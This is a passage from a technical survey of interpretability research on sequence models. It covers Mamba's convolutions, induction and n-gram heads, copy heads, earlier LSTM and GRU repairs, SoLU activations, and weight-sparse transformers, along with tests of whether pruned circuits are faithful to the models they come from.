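The convolution also matters for learning statistics from the context. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), the models had to predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the last few. A full Mamba failed at this without the convolution, but a stripped-down Mamba that kept it succeeded. The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that removing the convolution from Gated DeltaNet raised the final loss on web text from 3.929 to 3.942. An average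 over all tokens can hide a large effect on the few that require recall, so the two results are compatible.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, which suits a convolution well. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to remove this regularity. A random grammar generates each string. Its rules produce groups of symbols, which can be nested, and the last symbol of each group is the parent of the others.

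The model gets a symbol as its query and has to return that symbol's parent. Suppose one rule produces p, a nested group and t, and another rule turns the nested group into r q. The string is then p r q t. The parent of r is q, which comes right after it, but the parent of p is t, three places later. Because the distance varies, the model can't find the parent by looking a fixed number of tokens back.

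Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width on this task, even though its convolution seems designed for the easier one. The interventions mostly gave the same results as before. Attention and Based stored the association at the value, and Mamba retrieved the answer within a single layer.

Without short convolutions, Mamba still scored 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based, but Mamba's mechanism had changed. Restoring the value between the two layers now brought back most of the lost probability, so the first layer was moving information about the key to the value and the second was retrieving it. This is two-layer induction, as in a transformer, but with an SSM replacing attention in both layers.

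Mamba does this task well with or without the convolution, but the convolution changes which of two workable mechanisms training finds. An explanation of the model without convolutions would therefore be wrong about where the standard model stores the association. The mechanism is slightly easier to locate in the model without convolutions, because the intermediate result appears between the layers, where researchers can find it with an ordinary intervention. Nobody tested whether people understand either model better.

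It is less clear why Mamba could do without convolutions on Treecall but not in the recall experiment, because the two experiments differ in more than the distance between key and value. Treecall had 20 symbols instead of 8,192, and the models trained for 32 passes through the data instead of 16. All the Treecall strings also came from one fixed grammar, in which some parents are more likely than others, so the models often gave the right answer even after the researchers had corrupted the key. A high score on Treecall therefore partly reflects memorised regularities.

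To see how much the models had memorised, Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs out of training. Attention at width 256 got 95.6% right on pairs it had seen in training and 68.1% on new ones. Models that used induction did not generalise better than those that used direct retrieval. Attention and Mamba have different mechanisms, but both did better than most other models on new pairs. H3 sometimes beat Mamba on new pairs despite scoring poorly on familiar ones. Finding a recognisable mechanism such as induction therefore does not guarantee that a model has learned the general rule.

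### What restoring an activation leaves open

When restoring the activation at the value brings back the answer, we know that this activation contains enough information about the key. We don't know how that information is encoded or how the next layer uses it. Koren and colleagues could say more only because they had simplified the model until they could write down its whole computation.

Restoring an activation also tests whether it is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. To test necessity, researchers would have to copy the corrupted activation into the clean run. The answer would survive this change if the model kept a second copy of the association elsewhere. Researchers can also find only what lies at the positions and components they test, as the unexpected role of the next key showed.

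The clean results may also be partly due to the small models and simple tasks. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also copied activations between inputs in Mamba, but found no circuit that was sufficient on its own. Its most influential kind of circuit scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and the paper concludes that several circuits cooperate. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which studied Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, reports that the causal location of a behaviour in Mamba-2 is not unique.

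That work on larger models also subtracts the effect of intervening on random components, a control that becomes important when effects are partial. Arora and colleagues needed it less because their interventions at the other two positions served as controls and restored almost nothing.

### Building the mechanism into the model

Another way to test an idea about a mechanism is to build it into models that lack it. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a more general form of induction. In the paper's task, each input consists of 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language generated by a random finite-state machine, and the model has to predict the next symbol. Every input uses a different language, so the model has to learn the rules from the context.

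Nine of the ten architectures learned associative recall from 5,000 examples, so the task barely distinguished them. On the artificial languages, transformers were clearly better than the rest. Unless they had a very large amount of training data, most of the other models did worse than a simple n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol by counting what followed the last few symbols earlier in the input.

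Akyürek and colleagues then looked inside a transformer with eight layers and one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which let each position collect information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attended to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens. They call heads of this kind n-gram heads. For example, if the input is A B 5 C B 7 A B, an ordinary induction head matches only the final B and attends to both 5 and 7, while a head that matches A B attends only to 5.

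The evidence that the transformer relied on n-gram heads was indirect. Attention patterns showed the heads matching sequences, and probes could recover the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences more accurately from transformers than from other models. The transformer's predictions also resembled those of a small network that received only n-gram statistics. None of this shows that disabling the heads would change the transformer's predictions.

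But the mechanism was simple enough to write down as a layer:

outputₜ = W₁hₜ + W₂·(average of hⱼ over all matching positions j)

A position matches if the n tokens before it are the same as the latest n tokens. The matching rule is fixed, and the model learns only W₁ and W₂. The researchers added heads that match one, two and three tokens to RetNet, a linear attention model with a fixed decay, and to GLA. They also trained 340-million-parameter language models in which sets of these heads replaced two ordinary layers.

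| Model | Accuracy on artificial languages | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.800 → 0.940 | 16.55 → 15.86 |
| GLA | 0.526 → 0.946 | 15.65 → 15.24 |
| Transformer | 0.926 without added heads | 16.96 → 15.82 |

With heads that match a single token, GLA reached 0.819 on the artificial languages, and adding two-token matches raised this to 0.929. On ordinary text, single-token heads alone lowered its perplexity only to 15.54.

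These results show that the computation is useful and support the diagnosis that RetNet and GLA lacked it. The transformer's result is harder to reconcile with that diagnosis, because it had the largest gain on ordinary text, 6.7%, even though transformers can form such heads by themselves. Akyürek and colleagues infer that models of this size don't learn the mechanism well from text.

Trying to teach a model the mechanism through its training data has worked less well. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) mixed artificial copying examples into the training text. Models trained only on natural text had lower perplexity at every size, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

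Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, offer a different explanation of why built-in copying helps. They added a copy head to the output of models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It assigns a weight to each earlier position, and the weights of positions that hold the same token add up to that token's copy probability. The final prediction mixes this with the model's ordinary prediction:

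p = (1 − λ)·p_ordinary + λ·p_copy

The model computes λ, the share of copying, at every step. On documents unlike the training data, the copy head lowered the perplexity of the largest models by 0.5 to 1.5 points, while using about 3% more computation.

An ordinary output layer turns an activation with perhaps a thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. During training, the error signal passes back through the same narrow layer, and in the smallest model it lost more than 99% of its size there. The copy head gives the signal a wider path. When Godey and Artzi stopped the signal from passing through the copy head into the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. The copy head also didn't help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is too small to create the bottleneck. Built-in copying therefore helped the models with larger vocabularies mainly by improving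 training. This could also explain why n-gram heads helped a transformer that could already form them.

The copy head also changed what the rest of the model learned. Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a random sequence twice and counted the attention heads that attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. When the input totaled 128 tokens, models with a copy head had 4 of these induction heads, while standard models had 13 to 15. They conclude that the copy head takes over work that standard models spread across many heads. The count is consistent with this, but it is based on attention patterns. Switching off the copy head in a trained model would test the conclusion more directly.

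Adding a copy head may move part of a model's copying to a place where people can read it exactly. Suppose λ, which sets the mix between the ordinary prediction and the copy head, is 0.5. If the ordinary prediction gives the token 3 a probability of 0.2, and the copy head puts a weight of 0.6 on the only position that holds a 3, the final probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Exactly 0.3 of that came from copying that position. But the rest of the network still computes λ and determines where the copy head puts its weight, and the formula doesn't explain how.

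## Earlier models in which repair and readability were tested together

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far only for accuracy. In a few studies between 2018 and 2021, they improved a sequence model and also assessed whether people could follow its computation. They judged this from plots, counts of units and extracted rules, rather than by testing whether people could predict the model's answers. These studies used LSTMs, GRUs and small transformers, and are now mainly of historical interest.

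### Correcting a lost subject

In "the dog near the trees barks", the verb has to agree with "dog", not with the closer noun "trees". *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied how an existing LSTM language model with two 650-unit layers handles such sentences. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, with random words of the same grammatical type. The model got 78.1% of the natural sentences right and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

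To find out where the LSTM lost track of the subject's number, the researchers trained probes, or diagnostic classifiers, on its activations. They trained one classifier for each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. When the LSTM chose the right verb form, classifiers trained at one position between the subject and verb also worked at the other positions in between, so the LSTM kept the number in a fairly stable form. When it chose the wrong form, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. After such a noun, their accuracy fell below chance.

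The researchers then used classifiers to correct the model. They paused the LSTM after the subject and shifted its hidden state and memory cell slightly in the direction that reduced the classifiers' error. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with weights w gives "plural" a probability p, and the change is

h′ = h + 0.5(y − p)w

where y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. If the subject is plural and p is 0.3, the new state is the old one plus 0.35 times w. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

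Accuracy rose to 85.4% on the natural sentences and 75.6% on the nonsense ones. These gains amount to 3 more correct sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369, so the nonsense sentences provide the firmer evidence. The experiment indicates that the LSTM uses the information the classifiers found, which the classifiers' accuracy alone couldn't show. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have strengthened this evidence.

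The method is seriously limited as a repair because it uses y, the correct answer for the sentence being tested. Reading the model made the correction possible, but the correction left the LSTM's weights unchanged, so the model was no easier to read afterwards.

### Teaching a model where to look

The next repair changed how a model was trained. In the lookup-table task, each table turns every three-bit string into another one, and the model has to apply two tables in a row. For the input 001 t2 t1, table t2 turns 001 into 000, and t1 turns 000 into 011, so the model outputs 001, 000, 011. With eight tables there are 64 ordered pairs, and a model that has learned the tables separately can apply a pair it has never seen.

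*Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses one GRU to read the input and another to write the output, with attention linking each output step to the input. Without guidance, these models were nearly perfect on the training data but never averaged more than 30% on held-out data, whatever their size. Attentive guidance adds a training penalty for attending to the wrong token. At each output step the penalty is −log a, where a is the attention weight on the right token, so a weight of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.11.

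In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) trained five networks with guidance and five without, all with the same architecture. The table gives their average accuracy.

| What training left out | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs for each pair of tables | 21% | 100% |
| Some pairs of tables | 22% | 100% |
| Pairs with one table that appeared only by itself | 5% | 93% |
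| Pairs of two such tables | 2% | 87% |

The guided models of Hupkes and colleagues attended almost perfectly to the right tokens. This makes their attention easy to read, but they were trained to produce exactly this pattern. Baan and colleagues provide more informative evidence because they examined parts of the network that the guidance didn't supervise directly. They counted how many of the 512 units in the reading GRU a classifier needs to identify the current table with 95% of the accuracy it reaches using all of them. It needed 2 units in the guided networks and 35 in the unguided ones. With all the units, the classifier was almost perfect for both, so the unguided networks also had the information but spread it across more units.

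They also moved components between networks to test which parts matter. They put a component from an unguided network into a guided one, froze it and retrained the rest with guidance. On the hardest test, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% with the unguided reading GRU and to 12% with the unguided writing GRU. No guided component significantly helped when moved into an unguided network.

In another experiment, Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of units with the strongest weights, about 26 in each GRU. Accuracy fell to 12.4%, but after 20 more passes through the training data it reached 92.5%, above the original 82.3%. A network this small is therefore enough for the task, but the intact network had also relied on other units. Because both experiments retrained the networks, neither shows exactly how the original ones worked. Disabling only the two units that identify the table would have been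 a more direct test.

Hupkes and colleagues came closer to testing the role of attention. When sequences contained more tables than those in training, the guided models' attention became diffuse and their accuracy dropped rapidly. When the researchers supplied the correct attention pattern, accuracy was almost always perfect, even on very long sequences. The models therefore seem to fail on long inputs because they don't produce the right pattern, not because they can't apply the tables.

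### Pulling the state towards a few points

A finite automaton is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. People can read this rule directly. The state of an ordinary recurrent network can take a continuous range of values, so researchers had to group similar states after training to get an automaton, and that automaton might not match the network.

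Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, built the grouping into the network. After each ordinary update, which gives a vector u, the network compares u with k learned points called centroids. It then sets the new state to a weighted average of these points:

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ)

h = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is a centroid, αᵢ is its weight, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the best match dominates.

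Suppose the network has to accept strings that contain only 1s. Centroid A = (4, 0) stands for "only 1s so far" and centroid B = (0, 4) for "a 0 has appeared". The state is at A when the network reads a 0, and the ordinary update gives u = (0.1, 0.9). The scores are 0.4 for A and 3.6 for B. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.04 and 0.96, so the new state is (0.16, 3.84), very close to B. With τ = 0.5, the weight of B rises to 0.998.

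To extract the automaton, the researchers record every step in the data as a transition, such as "A, 0 → B" for a move from state A to state B on the symbol 0. For each combination of state and symbol, they keep the most frequent next state. Wang and Niepert proved that, as τ approaches 0, a GRU with centroids behaves exactly like a finite automaton. The proof doesn't cover LSTMs, whose memory cell can carry information that the centroids don't capture.

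In their experiments, GRUs with 50 centroids and τ = 1 used only as many centroids as the task required. The extracted automata were correct for five of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple artificial languages. The other two grammars are state-tracking tasks, one involving even counts and the other counting modulo 3. Neither the ordinary GRU nor the one with centroids learned them fully, and the automata extracted for them were wrong.

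The accuracy gains came from LSTMs on different tasks. Checking whether parentheses balance at every depth requires a count that can keep growing, which no finite automaton has. Wang and Niepert therefore combined centroids with peephole connections, which let the LSTM's gates read its memory cell. They trained these LSTMs on parentheses up to five levels deep and on palindromes of up to 25 letters. The table gives the error rates on harder inputs.

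| Model | Parentheses, depth 10–20, up to 100 symbols | Parentheses, depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | Palindromes, up to 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33.4% | 54.3% | 31.2% |
| With peepholes | Not reported | Not reported | 28.4% |
| With centroids | 25.5% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 0.1% | 2.0% | 10.5% |

On palindromes, neither change helped much without the other. We can't tell whether the same is true for parentheses, because that comparison didn't include an LSTM with only peepholes. Success also depended on the amount of data. When the combined model was trained on about 1,000 sequences instead of 22,000, its error at depths of 10 to 20 was 18.9%.

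Wang and Niepert plotted the activations of a ten-unit version of the repaired model on a string of parentheses. The hidden state had two main values, for accept and reject, while one unit of the memory cell tracked the nesting depth. The ordinary LSTM kept the count mostly in its hidden state, where it drifted. The repaired model looks much simpler in the plot, but this interpretation is based only on inspection. They could have tested it by changing the stored depth and checking whether the answer changed accordingly.

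Making the state more like that of an automaton can also reduce accuracy. In a journal version, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) tried two methods that push the state closer to a single centroid. On film reviews, the error rose from 9.2% with the weighted average to about 11% with either method. On handwritten digits, which the model read one pixel at a time, it rose from 0.8% to 4.1% with one method and 6.7% with the other. Both methods did worse than an ordinary LSTM without the repair, which had error rates of 10.1% on the reviews and 2.3% on the digits.

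The centroids for film reviews were also harder to interpret than those for the artificial languages. The words most likely to lead to one centroid were "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", which clearly suggest a negative review, but for another they were "not", "or", "italian" and "never", which are less clear.

### Routing values through a transformer

*The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes the last of these repairs, which used neither supervised attention nor a fixed set of states. Transformers were trained to apply up to five lookup tables in a row and tested on nine or ten. They had to give the final answer without writing out the intermediate results. In the forward order, the input gives the starting symbol and then the tables in the order they are used. The backward order reverses the whole input.

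All layers of these transformers have the same weights, so each layer can apply any of the tables. Csordás and colleagues argued that a transformer also needs a way to leave a value unchanged until its turn comes. They added a copy gate:

h′ = g⊙u + (1 − g)⊙h

Here h is the old representation, u is the newly computed one, and g lies between 0 and 1. When g is 0, the layer copies h unchanged.

They also replaced softmax attention with geometric attention, which favours nearby matches. The weight of a position is the probability that it matches, multiplied by the probability that no closer position does. If the two nearest positions each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9 and the next gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The Neural Data Router combines this attention with the copy gate. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds. Guessing would give 12.5%.

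| Transformer | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position codes | 13% | 12% |
| Relative position codes | 23% | 13% |
| Relative position codes and copy gate | 99% | 19% |
| Choice of relative or absolute codes, and copy gate | 98% | 98% |
| Geometric attention without copy gate | 16% | 15% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% |

The transformers without a gate had fewer layers because deeper ones were hard to train, but depth alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used a different method to train 14-layer transformers without the gate, some did well in the forward order, but none generalised in the backward order.

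The rise from 19% to 98% in the backward order came from a repair suggested by a failed model's attention maps. The maps showed that the final position, where the model gives its answer, used a fixed distance to locate the last table, but in the backward order that distance grows with the input. The researchers therefore let the model use absolute positions as well. The repair's success supports this reading of the attention more strongly than the maps could by themselves.

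The researchers again inspected the gates and attention of the finished router. In the table-lookup example, the gates opened one after another as the results they needed became available, and most positions attended to their neighbour. The researchers also tested the model on ListOps, a task that involves evaluating nested operations such as minimum and median. On expressions deeper than those in training, its accuracy was 99%, compared with 79% for a transformer with relative position codes. In one example, an attention head linked arguments to their operations, and the model worked on two independent operations in parallel.

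These readings come from individual examples and from the heads that seemed important, and attention patterns can mislead, as they did in the flip-flop models. Keeping one gate closed in every layer would test the readings directly. If they are right, the model could never apply that gate's table, and its final answer would usually be wrong.

### Where the readability came from

Hupkes and colleagues also tested whether focused attention is enough by itself. They forced a model to concentrate its attention without specifying which tokens it should attend to, and generalisation didn't improve as much as it did with guidance. The repair therefore depended on information about the right tokens from people who already knew the algorithm. The same information produced the readable attention pattern.

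The guided networks formed small groups of specialised units without being trained to, so these groups are a better candidate for readability that came from the repair. But the supervised attention may have caused them directly, rather than by leading the networks to a better solution. Baan and colleagues cite *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) as evidence that models can find similar solutions without guidance. Counting the specialised units in those unguided models would help to separate the two effects.

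Wang and Niepert extracted correct automata only for languages on which the ordinary GRU had already reached 100% training accuracy, so the automata's readability didn't come from repairing a failure. The centroids made the state readable by limiting the values it could take. On parentheses, the repaired LSTM did much better, but the centroids alone produced little of the improvement, and the evidence for readability was a plot.

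The Neural Data Router is the best candidate for a model that became readable because of the repair, since its attention was not supervised. But Csordás and colleagues found some of the same ListOps patterns in the transformer with relative position codes, which was much less accurate on deeper expressions. Some of the readability also comes from the design, because a copy gate at 0 means that the layer leaves the value unchanged, whether or not the model has learned the right algorithm.

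## Models made sparse so that people can read them

The repairs described so far were meant to correct wrong answers, and any gain in readability was a by-product. Some researchers have instead tried to make models easier to understand. If networks pack several concepts into each neuron, as in the superposition hypothesis, then limiting how many neurons or connections a model can use may cause it to represent those concepts separately. A model is sparse when most of its activations, weights or attention links are zero, and researchers have tried all three kinds of sparsity.

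### Neurons that compete

The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward networks normally work independently. Each applies an activation function, such as the common GELU, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x), to its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one neuron alone represents a concept, with the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the model spreads the concept over all four, with the inputs (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the outputs have lengths of about 3.8 and 1. This difference favors giving each concept its own neuron.

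Using the SoLU activation function by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. With layer normalisation added after the SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To measure readability, members of the team rated neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it was strongly active, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the largest models, which had 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. The team rated only 60 neurons per model, so the 64-layer difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation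 but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two kinds, so the normalisation probably produced part of the gain.

The normalisation also gave the model a way around the competition. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number, and layer normalisation cancels any such common factor:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x))

If SoLU shrinks all the activity in a layer because the model has spread a concept widely, the normalisation scales that activity back up. Elhage and colleagues checked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that some concepts stayed hidden in weak activity while others became easy to read.

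The ratings would have missed these hidden concepts because the raters saw only strong activations. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for models designed to make strong activations consistent. Anthropic, where they worked, later turned to methods that leave the model unchanged. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

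### Competition only during training

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added gating weights that gave every neuron and attention unit a relevance score during training. The model made one prediction with all its units and another with only the k highest-scoring units in each layer, and training reduced the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers switched the gates off, which left an ordinary transformer.

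Selecting the top k provides little gradient for training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. The method therefore treats the selection as a softmax when computing the weight updates, with a temperature equal to the gap between the k-th highest score and the next. With the scores 5, 3 and 1 and k = 1, the temperature is 2. The model keeps only the first unit, but the updates use the softmax weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the other two scores can also change.

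The models had 3.6 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, two million simple stories written with a small child's vocabulary. Ferrao and colleagues tested them on indirect object identification, in which a model must identify who receives something. For example, it should complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They extracted a circuit for this task from each model and counted its edges, the connections between its parts. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and counted how many features the autoencoder used at a time. The table covers the version in which each layer selects its own units.

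| Model | Circuit edges | Active features | Perplexity | Total size (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| k = 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| k = 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| k = 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

Perplexity rose by 13–15% in these models, and by up to 22% in another version that selects units for the whole network at once. For one model of that version, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used the description to predict the neuron's activity. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.46 with the real activity, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model.

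The circuit comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested only one task and used the same extraction threshold for every model, so the circuits may differ in how well they reproduce the behaviour. The number of edges also doesn't change consistently with k.

Ferrao and colleagues concluded from the last column that their models were more readable although less sparse overall. In their view, specialised units matter more for readability than inactive ones. Lower sparsity is plausible, because nothing limits the number of active units once the gates are off. But L1 adds up absolute values, so it can rise even when fewer units are active. Activations of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) sum to 0.4, while (0.7, 0, 0, 0) sums to 0.7 with only one active unit. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the L1 values are for activations or weights. The higher L1 therefore doesn't establish that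 the models were less sparse in the usual sense.

### Removing almost all the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. If most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code, most with eight layers and a width of 2,048.

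After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.5, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.5. The next step can change a zeroed weight, so connections can return. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

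The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as a single or a double closing quote. To find the circuit for a task, they learned an on–off switch for each node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the running total. The search minimised both the task loss and the number of active nodes, with inactive nodes fixed at their average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

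A weight-sparse model and a dense model, which has ordinary nonzero weights, predicted code about equally well. When their circuits were compared at equal task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges. Comparing circuits at equal loss is better than using a fixed extraction threshold, which would let them differ in how well they perform the task.

A circuit found in this way is sufficient for the task almost by construction, because the search selects nodes that can do the task without the others. Testing whether the circuit is also necessary gives more independent evidence. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit, performance on the task dropped severely.

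Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Circuit size captures only part of readability. The team also tested whether each node in a circuit could work with just two values, which would make the node easier to describe. Limiting nodes to two values was generally easier in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

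### Closing a quote

The smallest circuit the team drew in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its task is to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it, which it does almost perfectly in two steps.

First, a feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening quote. One is a detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other encodes the quote's type and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Then an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the type from there. The model predicts a double quote if the type is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

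The researchers checked parts of this description by intervening on the model. Replacing the query with a true constant raised the loss on all the training text by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The simplification therefore preserved most of what the head does, even outside the task. Only some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine.

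Another circuit, which resembles the induction found in recall models, tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. An attention head copies the name `current` to the position of the value, and a later head uses the name to find that position. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit, because the computation doesn't divide as cleanly into readable parts.

### A failure found by reading a circuit

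The third circuit counts brackets. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An early attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token, so its output is the average of a signal present only at opening brackets. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

An average depends on the length of the input as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1 and that the threshold is 0.07:

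| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 200 | 0.01 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. Long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. Here dilution, which may also contribute to attention glitches, can be traced to a particular head.

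Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so reading a sparse model exposed a failure in models that nobody had read. The dense models may fail for a different reason, though. Disabling a similar averaging head in a dense model would help determine whether they use the same circuit.

Gao and colleagues report no repair, but the diagnosis suggests multiplying the average by the number of tokens. The long list would then give 0.01 × 200 = 2, the same as the short one. Training on longer lists might also help, as more varied data did for flip-flops, but a fixed threshold on an average would still fail on long enough lists. Neither change would help with the comment, where the model has to learn which brackets to ignore.

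The bracket circuit also shows how much work remains after pruning. Gao and colleagues chose their three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. To simplify this one, they removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace such a circuit without already knowing the task.

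### Bridges to dense models, and the cost

Reading a sparse model would be more useful if doing so helped explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained the bridges to translate accurately. They also ran hybrids, in which one model processes the input up to some layer and the other finishes, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

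The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They chose a readable channel in the sparse model, such as the one for the type of quote, and changed the dense model's activations by

Δ = s·(a′ − a)·w

Here a is the channel's activation on the actual input, a′ is its activation on the opposite kind of input, w is the bridge's translation of that channel, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. If a is 2, a′ is −2, w is (0.1, −0.3) and s is 1, the change is (−0.4, 1.2). On a string with double quotes, this kind of edit sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. A similar edit meant to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The team describes both experiments, which used four-layer models, as preliminary.

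Bridges matter because weight-sparse models need too much computation to replace dense ones. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed hardware could not close the gap completely. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Barez and colleagues likewise name unstable training and scale as the method's main limitations.

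Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The paper proposes studying sparse models up to the ability of the 2020 model GPT-3. It also suggests studying sparse models bridged to a larger one on a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

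### Whether the pruned circuits match the model

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeats the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. It reports that all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

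He then found evidence that pruning can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use. In one test, he used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, where the correct word is "he" or "she", needed about 10. In one circuit for that version, an attention head gave all positions the same weight, although in the complete model it attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active for men's names in the complete model, but in the circuit it was active only for women's names, with the opposite sign.

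The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, which means they used the wrong rule.

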